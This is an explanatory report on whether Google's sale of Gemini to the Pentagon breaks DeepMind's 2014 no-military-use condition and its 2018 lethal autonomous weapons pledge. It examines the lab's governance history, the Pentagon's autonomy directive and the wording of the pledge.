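# DeepMind's promises on military AI and the sale of Gemini to defense and intelligence agencies

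## Who made these promises, and who now builds and sells Gemini?

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory. It builds Gemini, a family of general-purpose AI models that can write, summarise documents, interpret images and produce computer code. Google offers Gemini to the public as a chatbot and sells access to it to companies and governments, armed forces among them. Under an agreement that the press reported in April 2026, the US Department of Defense can use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", wording that permits every use the law allows. (The department is better known as the Pentagon, and the Trump administration calls it the Department of War.)

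When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's founders said the deal barred military and intelligence use of DeepMind's technology. In 2018, DeepMind and its founders also signed a public pledge not to take part in or support lethal autonomous weapons. Whether anyone has broken these promises depends partly on how Google has since reorganised the lab and partly on what counts as a weapon.

### DeepMind and its buyer

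Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in September 2010. Hassabis and Legg had met at a neuroscience unit of University College London. The company began by having programs learn old video games, such as Breakout and Pong, without knowing the rules beforehand. The founders' larger aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Facebook held talks about buying the company in 2013 but did not reach a deal. On 26 January 2014, Google confirmed that it was buying DeepMind. Press reports of the price ranged from $400 million to $650 million.

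For nine years DeepMind kept its own name and management inside Google. Its executives spent much of that time seeking more autonomy but did not get it. In April 2023, under pressure from the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its in-house AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis ran the merged lab, which released the first Gemini models that December. Suleyman, one of the three people who negotiated DeepMind's sale to Google, had left DeepMind in 2019 for a policy job at Google and now works for Microsoft, a competitor.

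The lab relied on its owner for computing power as well as money. AGI research needs enormous amounts of computing power, which few companies have, and Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, suggested that this gives Google more leverage over Hassabis than he might like to admit.

### Who builds Gemini and who sells it

Google DeepMind designs and trains the models. Google Cloud, the division that rents computing power and software to other organisations, handles most sales of the models to them, and a subsidiary called Google Public Sector deals with government customers in the United States. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and its parent company, Alphabet, oversees all of them. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over the lab from Hassabis in August 2026, reports to Pichai as a senior vice president, whereas Hassabis had been chief executive.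 Some of the lab's employees see the lesser title as a further loss of influence for a unit that was once independent, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. If the lab and the sales side disagreed about a military customer, Pichai would make the final decision. Google does not appear to have published any rule that gives the lab's head a veto.

This arrangement complicates a promise about "DeepMind's technology". In 2014 that phrase had a fairly clear meaning, because DeepMind was a separate company with its own researchers and code. Gemini can't be attributed to DeepMind alone, because people from both DeepMind and Google Brain built it and trained it on chips that Google designs. Its basic architecture, the transformer, comes from a paper that Google researchers outside DeepMind published in 2017.

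One could therefore argue that Gemini is Google's technology, and that a condition written to protect DeepMind has nothing left to protect. One could also reply that the condition would have been worth very little if Google could cancel it by reorganising. The lab also kept the DeepMind name and, until August 2026, DeepMind's chief executive. Perrigo's article implicitly takes the second view, describing Google as selling "DeepMind's AI" to the militaries of the United States and Israel and treating the 2014 promise as gone. But nobody has published the text of the condition, so outsiders cannot check how it defined the technology or whether it provided for a merger.

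The separation between building and selling Gemini probably matters much less to the 2014 condition than to the 2018 pledge. By the founders' account, Google accepted the 2014 restriction, and Google Cloud is part of Google. DeepMind and its founders signed the 2018 pledge, but they do not negotiate cloud contracts. A lab can do no weapons work of its own while another division sells the lab's model to a customer that does, which leaves open whether the lab has "supported" the result.

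### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

In the ordinary sense of the term, a lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks human targets without a person deciding on each attack. A person may still switch it on and limit where and for how long it operates. Governments have not agreed on a legal definition, although international talks began in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress.

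The Department of Defense has its own definition in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. This includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which choose their own targets while a person watches and can call off the attack. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft is semi-autonomous, even if its guidance is sophisticated. A group of targets must be specific, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than any tank of a given model.

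The Pentagon's category is wider than the ordinary sense of the term, since the target need not be a person and the force need not be lethal. One example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that the US Navy has deployed on its ships since 1980. A sailor normally controls it directly, but when more missiles or aircraft are coming in than a person can track, the sailor can switch it to an automatic mode in which it finds and shoots at them by itself. In that mode the Phalanx is an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, though few people who worry about killer robots have it in mind.

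It can also be hard to tell a weapon's category from its hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites the Altius, a drone made by the defence company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, yet in a 2023 interview Anduril's chief executive described an operator making the final decision to attack. The same aircraft could be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on its settings and the orders of the unit flying it. A company supplying software for such a drone would have trouble knowing which kind of weapon it was helping to build.

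### The Pentagon's rule is not a ban

The central requirement of Directive 3000.09 is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require a human to approve every strike, though people often read it that way, and the directive does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service makes both points explicitly and adds that the US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and the circumstances.

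Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive under President Biden. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) points out that the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive and that its drafters left it out on purpose. Horowitz asks the reader to imagine a future air-to-air missile used where radio links do not work. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile. The missile then switches on its sensor, looks for a target with image-recognition software and destroys what it finds, and nobody can call it back. Horowitz considers this enough human judgment because accountable people decided to use force and to use this weapon. A supporter of the 2018 pledge might well disagree, particularly if the target were a group of soldiers on the ground. Horowitz concedes that software that hunts ships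 or planes is much easier to justify than software that must decide whether a person is a combatant.

The directive's requirements are procedural. All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must go through testing and legal review. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and from three before they enter service. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, as are supervised systems like the Phalanx that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", though a recent law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

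In June 2026 a Pentagon official told the news outlet NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive does not require this. The official may have been describing practice. Just Security found no reports that the United States has fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but it also found no direct statement from the Pentagon that it has not. Practice can change without a change in the rule, so it is a weaker assurance than a prohibition.

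The directive also binds only the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in American drone strikes. This is a sizeable gap for a company whose customers may include intelligence agencies.

The directive may have changed already or may change soon. The version described here took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced one from 2012. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The 90 days ran out in early September, and it is unclear whether a revised directive followed. The 2023 wording is therefore a reliable guide to what the Pentagon required until then, but it may not reflect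 current requirements.

A ban looks unlikely. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill with provisions that stress human judgment and responsibility, but the bill also largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes under a single headquarters. An internal memo of 30 November 2026 calls for the command to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Many of its drones may well be remotely piloted or semi-autonomous, and the memo is not evidence that Gemini will have any role in them.

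### Weapons, targeting software and office software

Most military uses of a model like Gemini would not involve putting it in a weapon. A clerk might use it to summarise a regulation or draft a letter. An intelligence analyst might have it read through reports and satellite images and propose a list of targets for an officer to approve. A drone might carry software that both chooses a target and fires. The promises treat these uses differently. As the founders describe it, the 2014 condition ruled out all military use, including the clerk's letter. The 2018 pledge concerns only lethal autonomous weapons, so it plainly covers the drone if the drone attacks people, but not the letter.

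The analyst's target list is the difficult case. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so it may not cover software that only produces a list at all. If the software is part of a weapon system, the Department of Defense counts finding possible targets and "cuing" them to an operator as a semi-autonomous function, provided that the operator still selects the target. In either case, the software does not require the senior review. Yet the list may affect the outcome more than anything in the weapon does. An officer with a few seconds for each name on a long list still formally makes the decision, but it is doubtful how much judgment that officer can exercise.

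Some analysts want to redraw the line for this reason. "Kill chain" is the military term for the sequence of identifying, tracking and attacking a target. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating a kill chain that runs on software as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security argues more modestly for clearer definitions. It notes that AI already automates or advises on parts of the kill chain in the war in Iran, and that defence contractors now promote "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out several steps in a row and propose courses of action to commanders. It is unclear where such a system would fit in the Pentagon's current categories.

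General-purpose models make the problem worse. The maker of a missile seeker knows what it is for, but Gemini can summarise both supply reports and surveillance reports through the same account. Whether it is serving as office software or targeting software depends on what the user asks and how the answer is used, and on a classified network the supplier may have little means of finding out.

### Timeline

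- **January 2014:** Google buys DeepMind, on terms that the founders say exclude military and intelligence use.
- **June 2018:** Google publishes AI Principles that rule out weapons and certain kinds of surveillance.
- **July 2018:** DeepMind and its founders sign the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised.
- **April 2023:** Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind.
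- **February 2025:** Google removes the ban on weapons and surveillance uses from its AI Principles.
- **December 2025:** The Pentagon launches GenAI.mil, an AI service for its staff, with Gemini as the first model on it.
- **April 2026:** The press reports the agreement that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks.
- **August 2026:** Hassabis becomes chairman of Google DeepMind, and Kavukcuoglu takes over the running of the lab.

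## What did Google agree to in 2014, and who was meant to enforce it?

Nearly everything the public knows about the 2014 condition comes from Hassabis, who helped negotiate it. He described it this way: "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". The quotation appears in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, a 2026 essay by Turner, a research scientist who left the lab that June. It probably comes from an interview with the journalist Steven Levy that the online magazine Backchannel published in January 2015, a year after the sale.

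Because the contract is unpublished, outsiders don't know whether the condition had an end date or what was supposed to happen if Google broke it.

There are still fairly good reasons to think that Google promised something of the kind. Hassabis described the condition while working for Google, which does not appear to have contradicted him. In a January 2023 TIME profile, he said that Google had been "very happy to accept" DeepMind's ethical red lines "as part of the acquisition". Two years later, Perrigo put it to Hassabis that he had signed a contract keeping Google from using DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Hassabis denied having compromised but did not dispute that the contract existed. This is weaker evidence than it may look, because the question was about compromise and TIME condensed the interview. But Google was by then selling AI to armed forces, and Hassabis would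 have found it convenient to say that the promise had been narrower than people thought.

There is less confirmation from Google's side. Alan Eustace, the senior vice president who led Google's scouting trip to DeepMind, told TIME that Hassabis raised the dangers of AI in their first conversation. Eustace replied that Google shared those concerns. His account supports the view that DeepMind's founders cared about misuse and that Google wanted to reassure them, but his published remarks do not mention the military or intelligence agencies.

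### Four versions of the wording

Later accounts word the condition differently, in ways that would matter to anyone trying to apply it. TIME reported in August 2024 that the lab's leaders had won a promise covering "military or surveillance purposes". In 2025, Perrigo wrote "military or weapons purposes" in his introduction to the Hassabis interview, but the question to Hassabis mentioned only military purposes. The table gives a plain reading of each version.

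| Account | Purposes ruled out | Office work for an army | Analysis for a civilian spy agency | Surveillance by police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, as quoted by Turner | Military or intelligence | Barred | Barred | Probably allowed |
| TIME, 2024 | Military or surveillance | Barred | Barred where it involves surveillance | Barred |
| Perrigo, 2025, introduction | Military or weapons | Barred | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
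| Perrigo, 2025, question to Hassabis | Military | Barred | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

Perrigo wrote all of the TIME pieces, so these four accounts are not independent evidence of the contract's terms, and the change from "surveillance" to "weapons" is probably one reporter's loose paraphrase. Hassabis's own sentence deserves the most weight because he took part in the deal and his version is probably also the earliest. In his wording, the condition covered intelligence agencies as well as armies and had no exception for harmless uses.

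The two versions also differ in whose use of the technology they restrict. Hassabis's sentence does not specify who must refrain from using it, so it seems to cover Google's customers, while Perrigo's question was about what Google itself would do. When Google Cloud sells a model to an army, the army is the user, so a lawyer relying on the narrower wording could argue that Google had not used anything for a military purpose. Hassabis's version leaves much less room for that argument. Without the contract, outsiders cannot tell which version is closer to what the parties signed.

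### What DeepMind wanted and why Google agreed

DeepMind did not have to sell, which gave its founders some room to ask for more than a good price. The fullest account of the deal is Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843 that drew on 25 sources, most of them anonymous. Hodson reports that the company had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched out a plan to fund its research by designing games.

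Google approached DeepMind in 2013. A team of executives flew to London, where Hassabis showed them a program that had learned to play Breakout through reinforcement learning, a method in which software plays a game millions of times and gradually favours whatever raises its score. Google was not working on the technique at the time. Eustace told TIME, "I loved them immediately."

Hassabis spent much of that year negotiating. Besides the red lines, the founders wanted DeepMind to operate as a separate entity, and Hassabis insisted that it stay in London. They also wanted to stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. The deal would give them money and computing power from Google that they did not think they could get otherwise.

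Facebook was the main rival bidder. Hassabis says he turned down a larger offer from Facebook, partly because Google accepted the red lines and Facebook did not. Fortune also reported in February 2026 that he sold to Google despite a higher offer from Facebook (now Meta). Press reports from 2014, however, said that Facebook ended the talks. Both accounts could be true if Facebook withdrew because it disliked the terms. If Hassabis's version is right, the founders gave up money partly to secure the condition, which suggests they took it seriously.

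Google's reasons are less clear, because no one from the company appears to have explained why it accepted a ban on military use in particular. Larry Page, who ran Google then, was sympathetic to DeepMind's aims. His father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and Page said early on that he had built Google solely to found an AI company. According to Fortune, Hassabis told Page that DeepMind might be the most important acquisition in Google's history.

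The condition probably also cost Google little or nothing in 2014. DeepMind had nothing that an army would obviously want to buy, and its best-known program played a video game from the 1970s. That may have made it a good time for the founders to ask. It also meant that Google agreed to the restriction before it had any idea how much money the restriction might one day cost it.

### The ethics board

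At the time of the sale, the technology news site The Information reported that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board. According to TIME's 2023 profile, the board was reportedly meant to make sure nobody crossed DeepMind's red lines. If so, the board would have enforced the 2014 condition.

Later accounts are vaguer. Later in 2014, 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* relayed an MIT Technology Review profile of Hassabis and described a board that would consider the dangers of AI. This is rather different from an independent board that enforces a contract. By the spring of 2016, the board apparently had members. *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016) described an internal board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, whose names Hassabis expected to disclose "shortly". He was also trying to set up an external board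 that several computing companies would share, but said that DeepMind's engineers did not yet need ethics advice when planning experiments.

The names were not released. When TIME asked for the 2023 profile whether the board from the acquisition existed, Hassabis said he could neither confirm nor deny it because it was "all confidential". He added that DeepMind's ethics arrangements had "evolved" since the sale. It is hard to see what legitimate interest this degree of secrecy protected. A company might reasonably keep a board's deliberations private, but outsiders can't rely on a safeguard if they aren't allowed to know whether it exists.

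TIME reported in 2024 that the independent board, which DeepMind's leaders had hoped would govern the uses of their technology, met only once. The meeting reportedly took place in August 2015 at SpaceX, the rocket company run by Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind. According to TIME, Google's AI Principles "soon" replaced the board, but Google did not publish those principles until June 2018. For almost three years in between, DeepMind seems to have had either a board that did not meet or some other internal body that Hassabis also called an ethics board, and the 2016 description could fit either.

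The board met only once, in August 2015, so it could not have reviewed any of the later sales to armed forces, whatever its formal powers. No published account says it had the right to see or block Google's contracts. The AI Principles that replaced it were a company policy that Google had written and could rewrite. TIME points out that even the original version did not rule out military customers.

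### The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement

Hodson's article describes a commitment that sounds much stronger. According to a person familiar with the transaction, Google and DeepMind signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale closed. Senior barristers in London drafted the contract, which gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's "core AGI technology", whenever it might be created. Hodson's source saw this as solid legal backing for DeepMind to keep control of its most valuable and dangerous work, and as far more than a cosmetic concession by Google.

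A second source, close to both companies, told Hodson that all three founders sat on the panel. Hodson does not give the panel's size or voting rules, so it is unclear whether the founders could have outvoted Google's members. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement, saying only that "ethics oversight and governance" had been a priority from the earliest days.

The terms of the agreement come from a single anonymous source, so they should be treated with some caution. It is also unclear how the panel with legal control of AGI was related to the board that met once. They may have been the same body, in which case the panel met only once. They may also have been separate, with the board giving advice and the panel having no role until AGI arrived.

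Even if Hodson's source was right in every detail, the agreement would have done little to prevent a sale to an army. It concerned AGI, and Hodson reports no clause about military customers, so the panel's control over a sale would have depended on whether the model counted as core AGI technology. In April 2025 Hassabis told Perrigo that AGI might be five to ten years away. By that estimate, the Gemini models of the time fell short of AGI, and Google could have sold them without the panel's permission. Gemini could still have counted as core AGI technology, since the technology behind AGI will exist before AGI does, and the agreement may even have been worded to cover that case. But someone would have had to argue this to the panel, and there is no public sign that anyone did.

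The 2014 condition and the Review Agreement therefore seem to have covered different things. As Hassabis described it, the condition barred a type of use for everything DeepMind made. The agreement gave a panel control over one future technology, AGI, and, as far as anyone has reported, let the panel decide how it would be used. The founders may have expected the two to work together. If so, the condition alone covered AI that was useful to an army but well short of AGI, and the only body reported to have been responsible for enforcing the condition stopped meeting.

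### What happened to DeepMind Health

DeepMind made another promise in these years, about medical records, which is a useful comparison because more of the story is public. In February 2016 Suleyman set up a division called DeepMind Health to build Streams, software that would warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. The work needed sensitive records from Britain's National Health Service. Suleyman promised in writing to keep patients' records entirely separate from Google's accounts, products and services, and appointed a panel of prominent people from British health care and technology to watch over the division.

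In November 2018 Google announced a health division. Five days later, news came that DeepMind Health would become part of Google's effort. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice, according to documents Hodson cites from freedom of information requests. The promise looked broken to Hodson. DeepMind answered that no contracts had yet moved to Google, that none would without the hospitals' consent, and that making Streams a Google service did not mean Google could use the data in other products.

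That defence may well be correct about access to data. Suleyman's promise was about data, and a change in who runs the software need not change who may read the records. Still, people who had relied on DeepMind's separateness from Google lost it with almost no warning, and the panel had no power to stop the change. One member, Mike Bracken, had already quit in December 2017 because he worried that the panel was more for show than for real oversight. Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director, an outside member of a company's board, and people familiar with the event told Hodson that Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, defended it by saying that its members had no duty of confidentiality and could speak in public.

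Huppert had a point. The health panel could complain publicly, and outsiders knew who its members were, neither of which could be said of the ethics board. A panel with the same freedom might have objected publicly to a military contract, but it could not have prevented one.

### The failed bid for independence

The founders evidently did not think their position inside Google was secure. From 2015 they sought a new legal structure to make DeepMind partly independent of its owner. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Alphabet had ended the talks that year. TIME, summarizing that report, said the aim was to prevent any single corporation from controlling DeepMind's AI. When TIME asked Hassabis about the attempt, he did not deny it but played down any suggestion that he thought the existing structure was unsafe.

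The founders would have had less reason to spend six years negotiating for more protection if the Review Agreement had given them as much as Hodson's source believed. They may have wanted to cover what the agreement left out, such as valuable AI that fell well short of AGI, or they may have concluded that a contract with their own parent company offered weak protection, but neither explanation is on the record.

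Of all the arrangements the founders tried for, this one might have given them the most control over a military sale, because a separate company can refuse even its largest customer, while a division generally can't refuse its chief executive. With its own legal standing, DeepMind could perhaps have licensed its models to Google on condition that Google not resell them to armies, and sued if Google did so anyway. That depends on terms nobody has published, and Alphabet might have insisted on the right to sell whatever it paid for. The reported aim of the arrangement was also broader than military use.

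Alphabet's reasons for refusing are hard to document, but money and a change of leadership may both have mattered. In 2017 DeepMind lost £282 million and spent £200 million on staff, while billing other Alphabet companies only £54 million for its services. Alphabet was covering those losses, so it had an obvious interest in keeping control of whatever DeepMind produced. When Hodson wrote in 2019, Page still ran Alphabet and was the closest Hassabis had to a boss. Pichai, who refused the founders' plan, replaced Page at the end of that year. After that, Hassabis's good relations with Page could do little for him.

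Hodson identified two further sources of leverage. Many of DeepMind's researchers were more loyal to Hassabis than to Google, and Google would rather have them at DeepMind than at Facebook or Apple. DeepMind also brought Google good publicity, particularly in 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. This leverage may explain why Google had interfered so little up to 2019. But loyalty could stop a sale only if Hassabis were prepared to leave over it and take people with him, and there is no public evidence that he has ever threatened to.

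### The committee that remained

By early 2023 DeepMind's main safeguard was its in-house Institutional Review Committee. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, chaired it, and its members came from across the company. If they disagreed, DeepMind's executives made the final decision.

The committee's best-documented case was about publishing research, not military AI. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that many leading AI models had been trained inefficiently, and they worked out how to get more capability from the same computing power. Hassabis told TIME that the committee had discussed whether publishing this research, known as Chinchilla, would help less scrupulous companies build powerful systems without proper safeguards. DeepMind published it, partly because, as Hassabis put it, "we weren't the only people to know". The reasoning is defensible, and the case suggests that the committee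 did discuss awkward questions, although the decision was DeepMind's to make and concerned only its own research.

The committee answered to DeepMind's executives, who had no known power over which customers Google Cloud, a separate division, sold to. When TIME asked Ibrahim what would happen if DeepMind's leaders disagreed with Alphabet's, or if someone crossed the red lines, Ibrahim said, "We haven't had that issue yet." TIME also noted that neither company had disclosed what legal power DeepMind had to stop its parent from using its AI for weapons or surveillance. Ibrahim's answer didn't mention any, which suggests that DeepMind may have had no such power.

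The merger with Google Brain followed within months. In April 2024, a DeepMind employee told TIME that military work "isn't really our decision any more". In a letter the next month, nearly 200 of the lab's staff asked for a new body to keep military clients from using DeepMind technology, which suggests they knew of no existing body that did this.

### Hassabis on trust and a seat at the table

Hassabis has since come to doubt that binding structures were the right goal. He explained the change to Sebastian Mallaby, whose biography of him, *The Infinity Machine*, came out in 2026. In remarks that Turner quotes, Hassabis said he had at first "wanted to ensure safety in a way that would be trustless". The term comes from cryptocurrency, where a trustless system works even if its users don't trust one another. A contract that gave an outside board control of AGI would be trustless in roughly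 this sense, since it would hold whether or not Google's executives meant well. Hassabis later decided to put his energy "into creating real trust" instead, so that he could help decide safety issues as they came up.

The case for this view is reasonable. Google owns DeepMind, pays its staff and supplies its computers, so a founder who wanted to enforce a contract against Google would have had to challenge his own employer. It is uncertain whether anyone could enforce the 2014 condition today. Contracts also become outdated in a field that changes this fast. DeepMind was a small laboratory whose programs played games when it was sold, and the people who drafted the terms could hardly have foreseen a general-purpose model that two merged laboratories built and a cloud division sells. An executive whom Pichai trusts can raise a problem that no clause anticipated, before Google signs anything.

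Outsiders can't check whether Hassabis's seat at the table influences Google's decisions. If he argues against a contract and loses, the public can't tell that he objected. A published contract with an independent board would at least have let outsiders notice a breach. Turner complains that the seat has produced no binding limits on the Pentagon's use of Gemini. Google's leaders would presumably respond by defending the deal itself.

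Hassabis's remarks are also about safety, and it isn't obvious that he would consider a sale to an army a safety issue. His lasting worry has been losing control of AGI or seeing it fall into the wrong hands. Someone with those priorities could sensibly compromise on military contracts to save his influence for decisions he thinks matter more, but that would leave the 2014 condition without its most important defender.

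Hassabis's change of mind is harder to assess because he tried binding arrangements first, and they had failed by 2021. He may have sincerely concluded from that experience that trust works better, or he may equally have been accepting the only option left. His published remarks don't show which.

Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's CEO in August 2026, in a restructuring that *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) linked to delayed models and a string of prominent departures. He now chairs the lab and, according to *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (Free Press Journal, 2026), is also Alphabet's chief scientist. The Alphabet post could bring him closer to the decisions Pichai makes for the whole company, but Google has not said whether either title gives him a say over military contracts.

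## What does the 2018 autonomous weapons pledge ask of those who signed it?

DeepMind's 2018 promise, unlike the 2014 condition, is public. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, announced it at an AI conference in Stockholm on 18 July 2018, shortly after Google decided not to renew Project Maven, a Pentagon image-analysis contract. The institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) is three paragraphs long and consists mostly of reasons and an appeal to governments. In one sentence, the signatories promise to "neither participate in nor support" lethal autonomous weapons, a promise that covers their development, manufacture, trade and use.

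### Why the signatories objected to these weapons

The pledge opens with the observation that AI will play a growing part in military systems and that people need to distinguish acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. The signatories were therefore not objecting to military AI in general, and could keep writing supply software for an army, for example.

The signatories argue that nobody should delegate to a machine the decision to take a human life, because machines would then be making decisions for which other people, "or nobody", would be culpable. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Australia who helped organise the pledge, gave a different reason. The Institute's press release, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018), quotes his view that machines "do not have the ethics" to decide who lives and who dies. Better moral judgment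 in machines would weaken Walsh's objection but not the one about blame. Defenders of the Pentagon's directive would dispute the point about blame, since in Horowitz's example of a missile that finds its own target, the commander who authorised the launch is still accountable. A signatory could reply that the commander never decided which particular people would die.

The pledge also argues on practical grounds that these weapons would be "dangerously destabilizing for every country and individual". They would remove much of the risk and difficulty of killing people and make it harder to trace an attack to whoever ordered it. Combined with surveillance data, they could become tools of oppression. One group acting alone could start an arms race that governments lack the means to manage.

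This is a prediction, and the text supports it mainly by reporting that thousands of AI researchers agree. Those researchers know a lot about AI but not necessarily about war. The Institute did acknowledge some objections. The frequently asked questions in *About the LAWS Pledge* (Conn, 2018) include whether such weapons might save lives by sparing soldiers and reducing harm to bystanders. One supporter answers there that any such technology eventually reaches "rogue" actors, who may include the governments that paid for it.

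The pledge defines the weapons only in passing, as "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention". The press release is more specific, describing weapons that can identify, target and kill a person when no human makes the final decision to use lethal force. It excludes drones under human control and autonomous systems that only defend against other weapons. A Phalanx gun shooting down missiles is therefore outside the pledge, even though the Pentagon classes it as autonomous. The release is not part of the signed text, but it is good evidence of what the organisers meant.

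### The call for laws

The signatories next call on governments to create "strong international norms, regulations and laws" against the weapons. They also note that 30 countries had endorsed a ban. One signatory, the British campaign group UNA-UK, said it had pledged to seek a ban. This makes the document sound more like a petition than a promise about the group's own conduct, which is understandable because the group makes no AI.

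Governments have not produced such laws. In March 2026, as they met at the United Nations in Geneva, Human Rights Watch urged them to strengthen safeguards in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing*. That September, ministers and UN officials were still asking states to begin negotiating a treaty. The Canadian think tank CIGI is pessimistic in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, noting that President Trump vowed in his 2025 National Security Strategy that America would dominate autonomous weapons.

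The pledge introduces the signatories' promise with the words "These currently being absent", referring to strong international norms, regulations and laws against lethal autonomous weapons. One could therefore read the promise as a stopgap that lapses once governments have acted. Even on that reading, it still applies because those rules are not yet in place.

### How the pledge differed from earlier letters

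The Institute had organised appeals about these weapons before. Walsh and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, announced an open letter in Buenos Aires in July 2015. Tegmark (2015) reports in *Open letter on AI weapons* that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people had signed it by then. The letter asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", according to the Future of Life Institute's copy. In 2017 more than 100 researchers and roboticists, including Suleyman, urged the United Nations to keep strict oversight of killer robots, Fortune (2018) reported.

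Both letters asked governments to act, and neither bound the people who signed. DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), a press report reprinted by a Pentagon information service, noted that the 2018 signatories were the first to pledge individually not to develop the technology. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, welcomed a shift "from talk to action". The 2018 text also drops the word "offensive" from the 2015 wording. An automatic border gun that fires on people might have escaped the 2015 wording as a defensive weapon. The 2018 text appears to cover it, because the gun would be lethal and autonomous, and the press release exempts only defence against other weapons.

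### Who signed, and in what capacity

By the day of the announcement, more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed. The Future of Life Institute lists "Google DeepMind" first among the organisations, but neither Google nor Alphabet appears there. The pledge ends with a call for technology companies to join, so DeepMind and its founders were publicly asking companies like their own parent to make the same promise.

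| Signatory | Capacity on the list | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Organisation, as "Google DeepMind" | Merged with Google Brain in 2023 |
| Demis Hassabis | Co-founder, DeepMind | Chairman of Google DeepMind |
| Shane Legg | Co-founder, DeepMind | Chief AGI scientist, Google DeepMind |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Co-founder, DeepMind | Works for Microsoft |
| Jeff Dean | Lead of Google Research and Machine Intelligence | Google's chief scientist until August 2026 |
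| Jay Yagnik | Google Fellow and vice president, Google AI | Vice president at Google |
| Raia Hadsell | Research scientist, DeepMind | Vice president of research, Google DeepMind |
| Anca Dragan | Professor, UC Berkeley | Joined Google DeepMind to lead AI safety work |

The Institute's press release used the name "Google DeepMind" in July 2018, nearly five years before the merger, so the name does not show that the merged lab signed the pledge again.

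Dean and Yagnik were senior Google executives, but listing their job titles did not make Google a party to the pledge. Several other people at Google also signed, including a director of robotics at Google Brain. The merged lab therefore drew on two groups of researchers who had signed as individuals, though only DeepMind had signed as an institution.

An individual's promise presumably still applies after a change of job, since nothing in the wording limits it to the position the signatory held in 2018. It therefore still applied to Suleyman when he moved to Microsoft, and to Dragan, who signed as a professor and later joined a company with military customers.

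DeepMind and all seven people in the table were still on the Institute's list in November 2025, nine months after Google had removed its own weapons ban. In August 2026 the pledge had 5,218 signatures and was still open to new ones. But a name on the list is weak evidence of what someone believes now, because people stay on it unless they act to get off, and the page doesn't explain how.

### What the text leaves out

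The pledge's most serious omission is that it doesn't define "support". The word could mean deliberately helping to build an autonomous weapon, selling something knowing that the buyer will put it in one, or selling it knowing only that the buyer might. The pledge also doesn't specify how direct the help must be. A chip supplier helps a drone maker, and so, in a sense, does a professor who publishes a better method for recognising objects in video.

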